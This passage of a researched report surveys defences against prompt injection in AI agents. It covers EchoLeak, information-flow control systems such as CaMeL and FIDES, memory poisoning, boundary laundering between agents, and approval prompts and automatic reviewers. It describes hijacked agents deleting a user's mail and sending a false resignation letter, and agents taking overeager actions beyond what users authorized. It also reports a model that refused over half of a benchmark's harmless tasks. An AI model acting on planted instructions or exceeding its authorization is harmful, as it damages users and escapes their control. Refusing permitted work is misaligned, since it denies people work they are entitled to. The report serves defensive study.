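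The 12 attacks all needed actions that the policy prohibited, so the result does not cover misuse of permitted actions. An agent allowed to comment on GitLab issues could still post a secret in a comment. Choosing the policy is also less reliable than enforcing it. The three models tested picked the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in every category. But for shopping tasks with a condition such as a price limit, they got both the policy and its values right only 81% to 97% of the time, so the user has to check those values before approving them.

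Adoption is a larger obstacle. The researchers wrote GitLab's 51-action sitemap by hand, and every other site would need its own, kept up to date. Where a sitemap is incomplete, ceLLMate leaves the agent about as exposed as it was before. It also can't yet check WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

### Vendors' tests and forecasts

Attacks on Anthropic's browser agent now succeed much less often in the company's published tests. In its August 2025 pilot, 23.6% of attacks succeeded before it added safeguards and 11.2% afterwards, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that none of the attacks in the original evaluation worked on its current models, even without the safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and now uses stronger attacks from professional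 testers. Without safeguards, those attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's probes and action classifier switched on, the rate was 0% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5.

Because of these results, Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve each action. A classifier now compares every proposed action with the user's request, though users can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic still advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or medical information, or open work accounts with sensitive company data. This advice excludes much of the work people might want an agent to do in a logged-in browser.

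Anthropic's rates and those of Wang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested other products and older models, and gave the agent the private data just before the attack. Anthropic tested a full set of safeguards against attacks it had collected. Neither result predicts how well the products will resist an attacker who studies the current safeguards.

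None of the three main vendors promises a complete solution to prompt injection. OpenAI has conceded that it may never be fully solved and compares it to the scams that people fall for. Google calls it an open challenge. On its safety page, Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in one internal test but still warns that the risk is not zero.

### The inbox and EchoLeak

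Someone using a browser agent can stay on familiar sites, but an email user can't accept mail only from familiar senders, because an address is useful only if strangers can write to it. Spam filters remove many frauds, and mail services can check which domain a message came from, but an injection can pass both as one plain sentence in a genuine-looking invoice from a correctly identified sender. Attachments and calendar invitations can also carry injections.

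The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mail, documents and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak other material from its context if Copilot later retrieved the email. The employee did not have to open the email or click a link.

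Several protections failed together. Copilot placed mail from outsiders in the same context as internal documents, and its injection filter did not recognise the message as an attack. The program that displayed Copilot's answer could then load content from an address the model had written, because the request went through a Microsoft domain on the allowlist. As in the later Claude Cowork leak, an allowlist entry permitted more than intended. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said it had affected no customers. It repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but published little detail about the repair.

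### Limits on reading and sending

EchoLeak did not require permission to send email, so removing that permission from an assistant isn't always enough to stop an attack. In a demonstration from Anthropic's 2025 pilot, a malicious email about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's messages. In another demonstration, at OpenAI, an automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked the Atlas agent for an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI has since trained the agent against this kind of attack.

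| Limit | What a hijacked assistant could still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Leak mail by another route, such as the browser | Replies, filing and deletion |
| Drafts only | Leave a harmful draft for the user to send by mistake | Sending without a final check by the user |
| Fixed recipients | Send private or false messages to permitted people | Writing to new contacts without first adding them |
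| Confirmation before sending | Send anything the user approves | Unattended sending |

Read-only access would have prevented both the deletion and the resignation. It is also easy to obtain, because the main mail services offer read-only OAuth scopes. Anthropic similarly argues that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access much more widely than one that can change live data. The catering assistant can compare an invoice with an order using read-only access, and would need more only when the user asked it to contact the caterer.

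ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts both write actions and network access. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web and turns off agent mode. On personal accounts, it also blocks connected apps from making changes that conflict with its protections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Blocking image retrieval closes the kind of route EchoLeak used. Willison (2026) noted in June that the mode was reaching personal accounts, including free ones.

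Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less useful. With agent mode off, ChatGPT could not check the caterer's order page. Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop an injection from changing an answer, so a malicious invoice could still cause ChatGPT to report falsely that the totals match. OpenAI recommends the mode only for people and organizations that handle sensitive data.

An assistant that can draft email but not send it keeps more of its value, because writing the message is usually most of the work. A mail service can enforce this limit only if its permissions separate drafting from sending. Microsoft has one permission for sending and another for editing a mailbox, which covers creating drafts but also deleting mail. Google's permission for managing drafts also allows sending, so a draft-only assistant for Gmail needs a runtime or broker that blocks requests to send.

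Limits on recipients suit routine work with known contacts. Microsoft Exchange and Google Workspace let administrators restrict the addresses an account can write to. This works well if the agent has its own account, but on the user's account it would restrict the user too. For workplace accounts in Lockdown Mode, OpenAI similarly advises administrators to enable an app's write actions only if they are confident that people they trust, and no attacker, will be able to see the result. With a limit on recipients, an agent can still send a message to the wrong person on the allowed list. The chief executive would be on most employees' lists, so this limit would not have stopped the resignation.

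Confirmation before sending is the most common limit in current products. OpenAI designed Atlas's agent to ask before it sends an email, Chrome's agent tries to pause before sending messages, and Claude in Chrome offers manual approval. The user keeps nearly all of the agent's abilities but has to be present. A confirmation would probably have caught the resignation letter, provided it showed the recipient and the full text. It protects less well against a plausible reply that includes a confidential paragraph, especially once approval fatigue sets in. A runtime could prompt less often by sending replies within an existing thread automatically and asking only about new recipients and attachments, but an attacker who started the thread would then receive the reply without any check.

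## Tracking untrusted data through tool calls

A confirmation prompt can show the user an outgoing email, but it usually doesn't show where each sentence came from. A limit on recipients checks the address, but not whether the message repeats a private figure from another email, or whether the request to send it came from the user or from an invoice.

Information-flow control tracks untrusted data through an agent's tool calls. The runtime attaches a label recording its source to each piece of data the agent reads, and every result inherits the labels of the data that went into it. Before each tool call, code outside the model checks whether a rule allows data with those labels to reach that tool. Dorothy Denning published the underlying theory for conventional computers in 1976. The approach suits agents because the check doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack.

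### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES. A label in FIDES has two parts,

ℓ(x) = (t, R)

where t is T if the data x is trusted and U if it is untrusted, and R is the set of people who may read x. If x has the label (t₁, R₁), y has the label (t₂, R₂) and the agent derives z from both, then

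ℓ(z) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The symbol ⊔ means taking the more restrictive value, so z is trusted only if x and y both were. The symbol ∩ means keeping only the people who appear in both sets.

Suppose the catering assistant reads the caterer's invoice and an email in which the user's sister mentions the most they can spend. The invoice is labeled (U, {user, caterer}) and the email is labeled (U, {user, sister}). Anything the model writes from both is labeled (U, {user}), so the runtime should not send it to the caterer automatically.

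In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that two rules are enough for most tool calls. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the model chose it in a trusted context and every argument that needs to be trustworthy is trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows a call that sends data d to recipients P only if

P ⊆ R(d)

which means that every recipient was already allowed to read the data. Kolluri and colleagues apply the trusted-action rule to calls with lasting effects. For calls that send data out, they accept either rule. A user can therefore ask directly for a private file to go to a new person, but a hijacked agent can send it only to people who could already read it. The permitted-flow rule alone would not prevent an injection. It would stop the agent from telling the caterer about the budget, but not from sending the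 caterer a false order.

The same labels catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer the emails in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply without approval.

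### Why labels alone block too much

A language model reads its whole context as one sequence, so software cannot easily tell which sources influenced a given sentence of its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so once the agent has read one untrusted email, everything it produces must be treated as untrusted. The trusted-action rule then blocks every consequential call for the rest of the session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

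Costa and colleagues tested the rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. A basic agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without the rules and 37.5% with them. On the Slack tasks, its completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

Researchers have suggested several ways to make labels less restrictive. One is to identify which messages influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source, and narrower labels for signed documentation. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which tracks the private records the agent has encountered and uses a language model to check whether an outgoing message reveals any of them, even in paraphrase. This lets harmless messages through, but the decision then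 depends partly on a model that could make a mistake.

Another solution, which Willison proposed in April 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model has the tools and refers to the quarantined model's answers by variable name, without seeing their contents.

### CaMeL step by step

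*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that turns the Dual LLM pattern into a program with labelled data. In the paper's main example, which Willison reproduces in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

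The privileged model sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, which in outline looks like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = extract(notes, "document Bob asked for")
address  = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
document = fetch(name)
send(document, to=address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, with tags that record their source and who may read them. For each of the next two lines, it gives the quarantined model the notes and the form the answer must take, such as a valid email address. Both answers inherit the notes' tags. The interpreter then fetches the document, which has its own tags.

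Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the email tool's policy, which might require a trusted recipient. If the user's settings already list Bob's address as trusted, the interpreter sends the document. If not, it can prompt the user or block the email.

An instruction planted in the notes cannot make the agent delete files or search the mailbox, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anyone opened the notes. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and under the plain Dual LLM pattern, the document would go to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and used CaMeL's tags to fix it. The tags record that the address came from the notes, however plausible it looks.

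The separation also helps privacy because the company that runs the privileged model never receives the user's documents. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents, models CaMeL in it and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that the program's tests accept as trusted. CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so it may detect a violation partway through the task. *CaMeLoT* (2026) proposes checking a plan against its policies before it runs.

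### FIDES and plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's plan can branch, as in "if there is no invoice, tell the user", but the model must write every branch in advance. FIDES is more flexible because it returns to the planning model after each tool call. It hides part of a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can open a variable and read it in full, but the context then becomes untrusted, and the rules restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

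In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The planner first has a quarantined model check for a request, and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. A single yes or no cannot carry new instructions to the planner, though a hostile email could still cause the agent to create a false meeting.

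The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with labels and rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Under the same rules, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, which was better at handling variables. Without the rules, 152 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding text therefore prevented most of the attacks. With the rules on, none succeeded against either agent.

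The zero is partly due to the setup. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A developer who labels a real mailbox has no list of attacks to work from. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works, but it does not test whether people will label their data correctly.

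Many of FIDES's failures were by design. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Some banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent. Better models will not remove this conflict, because the user has asked the agent to let outside text determine its next action.

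### Planning around the rules

FIDES and CaMeL do not give the planning model the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and have its next step blocked. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia gives the model the label of its context and the rule for each tool, and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time but makes a mistaken approval more dangerous, because any hostile instruction in the email becomes trusted too.

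On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, a basic agent with labels 35.5%, and a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action 24.3%. These figures support Kolluri and colleagues' argument that earlier studies overstated how much information-flow control reduces task completion. Those studies reported losses of up to 30% in completed tasks, but they compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that would, in practice, need someone to approve their actions.

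Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that tests browser agents on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and took about as many steps as the basic agent. However, the tasks suited it well because the user only wanted to leave a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

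### Six design patterns

Developers can use the same separation without tracking labels if they know what an agent is for. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend narrower agents in which untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger a consequential action, and they describe six patterns for building them.

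| Pattern | How it works | What injected text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
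| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference | Change the text or values behind the reference |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The runtime removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through retrieved data |

The action selector is the safest and least useful pattern. An assistant using it could open the latest invoice but could not compare it with the order. Map-reduce would suit a request to find all of this month's invoices and send them to an accountant. One model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, so a hostile file can cause its own inclusion in the list but cannot cause the user's tax records to be added.

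Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email and calendar assistant would lose little usefulness if its plan were fixed in advance, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on untrusted text. Untrusted text can still affect the content of those actions, however. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the quarantined model include confidential information in the draft, possibly in characters that do not appear on the screen. The assistant would be following the correct plan, and the user might not notice anything wrong. The patterns alone do not address this case, but CaMeL's record of permitted readers does.

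### The Rule of Two

An even simpler approach is to restrict a whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Because property C includes changing things, the rule, unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, also applies to an agent that could delete records or make a payment.

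Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox, which works differently under each pair of properties. With B and C, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. With A and C, it has no access to real private data, which is practical for a test system but useless for managing a mailbox. With A and B, it reads everything but sends email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The catering assistant would have to use A and B, because it must read a stranger's invoice in a private mailbox.

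An agent's combination of capabilities can also change during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the web and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. It should also lose the ability to alter internal systems, because the untrusted web text is still in its context.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply because a developer can check it without labelling any data. It is also blunt, because a session that has read one harmless newsletter faces the same limits as one that has read an attack. Chrome's site sets are similarly coarse, since they limit where an agent may type without tracking what it types. Meta warns that the rule does not replace least privilege, that a user may approve a harmful action without reviewing it, and that the rule suits some background agents badly because nobody is there to approve their actions.

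### Labels in Microsoft's products

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker might write a report that gets the agent to open a file of secrets, but the file is labeled private, so the runtime blocks the agent from posting its contents in a public comment. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one, which requires an extra model call.

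GitHub's own connector can now attach labels to its results, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, can enforce them. Both features are optional, and Copilot's is experimental and covers only some tools. The connector labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Enforcing these labels would have stopped a known attack in which a public issue led an agent to publish private code. But private repositories can also contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's pasted message, which the connector would label as trusted.

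Labelling other connectors takes more work. For each tool, a developer has to describe the form of its results, write a function that passes on labels, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing connectors and hopes to propose a common format for MCP.

Defaults matter because developers will forget to label some tools. According to the May announcement, Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now lists the default as untrusted and public, which is safer against injection but does little for secrecy. If someone forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the permitted-flow check will treat the salaries as public. Developers can change the default, and can also run the system without blocking anything to see which calls it would have stopped.

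### Agents that work on a screen

Information-flow control is harder to apply to an agent that looks at a screen and clicks. Such an agent normally looks again after every action, but CaMeL's planner must never see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes one large plan with branches for what might appear. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, another check compares the description with what the plan expected, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

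These plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved some small open models by up to 19%, probably because the planning method gave them more structure.

An attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if a plan includes closing a cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one could lead the agent to a malicious site. Policies on labelled data help little here because, unlike a call to an email tool, a click has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying structure and asking a second model for confirmation, but they also developed attacks aimed at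 each check's weakness.

### What the labels do not cover

If the labels and policies are correct, CaMeL and FIDES guarantee that untrusted text cannot determine which consequential actions an agent takes. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, since he has struggled with such settings himself despite two decades of work on application security.

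Correctly labeled untrusted text can still be false. An email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary or a wrong total. The runtime could show the user that the answer came from an untrusted source, but it cannot check whether the answer is right.

Kolluri and colleagues' policy lets an agent send data if either the request is trusted or the recipient is permitted to read the data. A user's request counts as trusted even when it is harmful, so this policy would have let the agent send the employee's credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Requiring both conditions would have prevented this, because the recipient was not permitted to read the credentials, but it would also block or require confirmation for many things that users want to share.

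CaMeL and FIDES also assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover a malicious skill unless the runtime treats the skill's text as untrusted. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent opens one website when a bank balance is high and another when it is low, an observer can learn something about the balance even though the agent never sent it. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because blocking every indirect flow would stop an agent from using almost any public tool after reading something private.

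Few outsiders have yet tested these systems with attacks designed to defeat them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one such defence held up well, but leaves testing CaMeL to future work.

### Poisoned memory

An agent with memory needs labels for untrusted data that persist between sessions. Zou and colleagues describe a group of agents that review and release software. Someone writes a comment containing an injection, and the reviewing agent repeats the false content in a stored summary. Later, another agent retrieves the summary, treats it as the team's own record and releases malicious code. The second agent never reads the original comment, so scanning its input for suspicious outside text would probably not help.

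Zou and colleagues address this by storing a label with each item in memory and passing the label on whenever an agent uses that item. In FIDES's formal model, data that a tool writes to storage likewise keeps the combined label of everything that influenced it. If the catering assistant saved a note that the caterer had changed banks, the note would still be untrusted a month later, and the assistant could not use it to justify a payment without the user's approval.

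Most OpenClaw-style agents could not adopt this just by adding a field to their notes. All four that Pirch and colleagues studied mix trusted and untrusted data in one context, so every note written after the agent reads its first email would have to be labeled untrusted. If the runtime loaded all those notes at the start of each session, the context would be untrusted from the beginning. The runtime could avoid this by loading only the notes a task needs or by keeping them in variables. Microsoft is considering letting the runtime relax labels when it condenses a long session. That would keep agents more useful, but a hostile sentence can survive the condensing, and shortening it does not make it more trustworthy.

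### Trust between agents

Untrusted text can also lose its label when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The system also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, following an instruction the researchers had planted in the database.

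None of the three agents broke its own rules. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted and never let them change its plan. But it inserted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator writes as a request from its user, so the planted text became part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source has this flaw, even if each agent is secure on its own.

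Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and another for variables, which the planner can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output, so the coordinator would have to write "send the attached summary to Julie" and pass the summary, with its labels, through the variable channel.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with five models and 949 attacks on each. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, 0.2% succeeded, all through boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded.

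The models behind this average differed widely. Without any CaMeL protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Fable 5's rate may be low partly because the model refused more than half of the benchmark's harmless tasks. For GPT-5.5, the benchmark could measure only the protection's drawbacks. The protection would help such a model only against stronger attacks, which the benchmark does not contain.

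On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks for groups of agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents, lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. For a developer who already uses CaMeL, adding this protection therefore reduces task completion only slightly.

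Multi-CaMeL applies to systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. If agents can message one another freely or share a memory, each of those channels would need the same separation of instructions and data.

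## Approval prompts, automatic reviewers and logs

When labels, allowlists and sandbox rules do not determine whether an agent may do something, most products prompt the user to decide. Suppose the catering assistant tries to run a script outside its sandbox. The runtime finds no rule that covers the request, so it pauses the agent and shows the user the command. It executes the command if the user approves, and otherwise returns the refusal to the model, which can try something else.

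Products differ in how often they ask the user for approval. According to Anthropic, in October 2025 Claude Code could read files and run a few harmless commands without approval, but needed it for most other commands and for changes to files. OpenAI's Codex lets the user approve a request once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

### What an approval assumes

An approval prompt protects the user only if it shows what the action will do, and the user understands it and is still paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command that runs a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80 of the reports, the runtime had approved the action automatically,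 in some cases because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session.

The user also has to judge whether an action belongs to the task. Deleting last year's invoices may be what the user wanted or a serious mistake, and the command looks the same in both cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must make these judgements while trying to get their own work done.

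### Approval fatigue in the usage data

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code, whose users approved about 93% of prompts. Adding a sandbox where commands could run without approval cut the number of prompts by 84%. Experienced users used automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted Claude Code more often while it worked.

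These figures are weak evidence of how well people decide. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1%, which OpenAI counts as a sign of usability. A 93% approval rate could come from careful users whose agents rarely ask for anything harmful, or from users who click without reading. The 84% figure measures interruptions, not mistakes. Experienced users may interrupt because they have learned when to watch, or because they let more through and have more to correct, and in both cases the interruption may come after the damage.

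Measuring the quality of approval decisions requires knowing which requests should have been refused. Anthropic ran such a test in 2026, and the website Hyrax reports the results. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was about to make the automatic reviewer the default, but the decline within a session is the best direct evidence of fatigue so far. Hyrax also reports a newer approval rate of 97% for individual prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do refuse things when decisions are infrequent and they can see the whole task.

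Fatigue does not explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted, simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action approved 40% of the excessive ones, although they saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. One of the seven excessive actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group allowed. Without it, the share falls to 32%. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people more permissive.

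Yan also tested two designs that prompt users less often. In one, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, but users approved them 46% of the time. In the other, users set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Prompting users less often did not make them more careful in this experiment.

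Developers seem to have similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, in which 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Both studies rely on volunteers' own accounts, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

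### Lessons from phones and browsers

People often ignored security prompts on phones and in browsers before AI agents began using them. In "Android Permissions" (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and that only 3% of survey respondents could answer three questions about what permissions meant. Users heeded some browser warnings more often. In "Alice in Warningland" (2013), a study of more than 25 million warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates.

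People do not ignore every warning. Whether they heed one depends partly on its design and probably on how often such warnings are false alarms. Most agent prompts concern harmless actions, which teaches users to expect the next one to be harmless too. Agent prompts are also harder to judge than phone permission prompts. A phone user decides whether an app may use the camera, while an agent's user has to judge a command the agent has just written for one step of a longer task.

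Asking users to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who gets tired, not an experiment on people. In the model, each extra prompt makes the reviewer less likely to check the next one carefully, so the safest policy is to ask about only some actions.

### How automatic reviewers work

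An automatic reviewer uses a language model a second time, to approve or block an agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code, called auto mode, as a preview in March 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By mid-November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

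Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original procedure. Claude Code runs some actions without review, such as reading files. It also edits files inside the project without review, because the user can check and reverse those edits through version control (software that keeps earlier versions of each file). Shell commands, web requests and calls to connectors go to the reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore cannot sway the reviewer with a persuasive explanation, and the reviewer never reads a hostile web page.

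The review has two stages. The reviewing model first decides quickly whether to allow the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if nobody is there to answer.

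OpenAI's auto-review checks fewer actions. Codex works in its usual sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven denied actions and asked the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions.

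Manual approval also leads people to remove protections. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had set a rule letting Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which permits almost anything. Claude Code drops such broad rules when it enters auto mode. OpenClaw users can now use Codex's automatic reviewer if they run OpenAI's models through Codex.

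### Error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had done more than the user authorized. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The reviewer's first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so adding the second stage increases misses but greatly reduces interruptions.

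Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, of which 10 are overeager. This mix is an assumption, since nobody has published the real one.

- Overeager commands blocked: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- Overeager commands missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- Harmless commands blocked: 990 × 0.004 ≈ 4

About two thirds of the blocks would be correct. If only one command in 1,000 were overeager, the reviewer would still block about four harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. This is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually only has to try again after a mistaken block.

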